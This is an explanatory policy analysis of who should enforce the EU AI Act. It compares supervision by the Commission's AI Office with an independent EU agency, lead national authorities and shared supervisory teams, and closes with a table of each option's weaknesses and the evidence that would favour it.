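Governments that kept some systems under national control justified this mainly by regulators' knowledge of their sectors. A medicines regulator already knows how hospitals use software, and a financial supervisor knows how banks judge borrowers. For police, border and court systems, sovereignty matters more, because inspecting such a system could give EU officials access to a criminal investigation or a judge's work.

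Member states also protected their control over trials of AI in vehicles and other products. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a February draft of the amendments, would have made national rules for these trials subject to Commission review. The final law only requires governments to notify the Commission.

Small states fear losing both influence and industry. In the EDPB, Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's, and both can help overrule Ireland, but neither country has a vote on what the AI Office does. There is less evidence that small states would lose industry. Ireland was still home to 16 of the 25 largest services three years after the Commission started supervising them, although its tax rate and its role in data protection would have been reasons for them to stay anyway. Small states could lose supervisors' jobs, which is a smaller loss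 but matters to a country that calls itself a regulatory hub. Luxembourg and Ireland have also resisted central supervision of crypto companies.

Critics of the Commission point out that it is a political body. It negotiates trade agreements, promotes European industry and proposes laws as well as enforcing them. Virkkunen is responsible for both the AI Office and Europe's "technological sovereignty", so American laboratories and campaigners could both suspect her of favouring European companies. Ireland's enterprise minister had a similar conflict as the country's contact point for the Act. The Commission also proposed the package that postponed the high-risk rules, partly to reduce costs for companies.

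Central enforcement also means that one weak authority can weaken enforcement across the whole EU. If the AI Office is so short of staff that it rarely fines anyone, breaking the rules can be profitable, just as it would be under a lenient home regulator. Every company would benefit, without having to move.

### Alternatives to the Commission

An independent EU agency would separate enforcement from trade policy. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is a possible model. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial firms, and a small board of full-time members will make decisions about them. That avoids the problem the European Banking Authority had in the Danske Bank case, when national supervisors voted on whether to condemn their colleagues. But an AI agency would need a new law and years of recruitment. EU case law also limits how much discretion legislators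 can give an agency, though in 2014 the Court of Justice let ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, keep its power to ban short selling because the law set precise conditions for using it.

The EU could also give each AI company a lead national authority with a duty to act, and let the Commission or another country take over if that authority missed a deadline. The 2020 DSA proposal worked roughly like this. A deadline can force a decision without improving it, and would not have raised the low fine that the DPC first proposed for WhatsApp. Lead authorities would also bring back the choice of regulator that the AI Act mostly removed.

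Shared teams would keep the AI Office in charge but add national investigators. The European Central Bank supervises the euro area's largest banks this way. Two people from each member state would add 54 to the 36 who evaluate models, if national authorities could spare them. But Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the United States, federal examiners had less control over banks when they shared the work with lenient state examiners. National members would therefore be more useful as investigators than as voters on the outcome.

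| Who enforces | Main weakness | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission | Political and trade pressure | It decides the OpenAI and Anthropic cases on their legal merits within about two years, whatever happens in trade talks |
| An independent agency | Slow to set up, and still a single point of failure | Commission cases stall during trade talks, or European companies get milder treatment for similar breaches |
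| A lead authority with a duty to act | Companies can choose the lead | From 2027, Irish data protection cases become faster and other countries rarely have to correct them |
| Shared teams | Lenient members can weaken the strict ones | Joint cases finish sooner, or find more breaches, than those the AI Office handles alone |

The AI Office could start forming shared teams now, because the amended Act lets it appoint national investigators, with their authority's agreement, for the systems it supervises. The other two alternatives would need new legislation.
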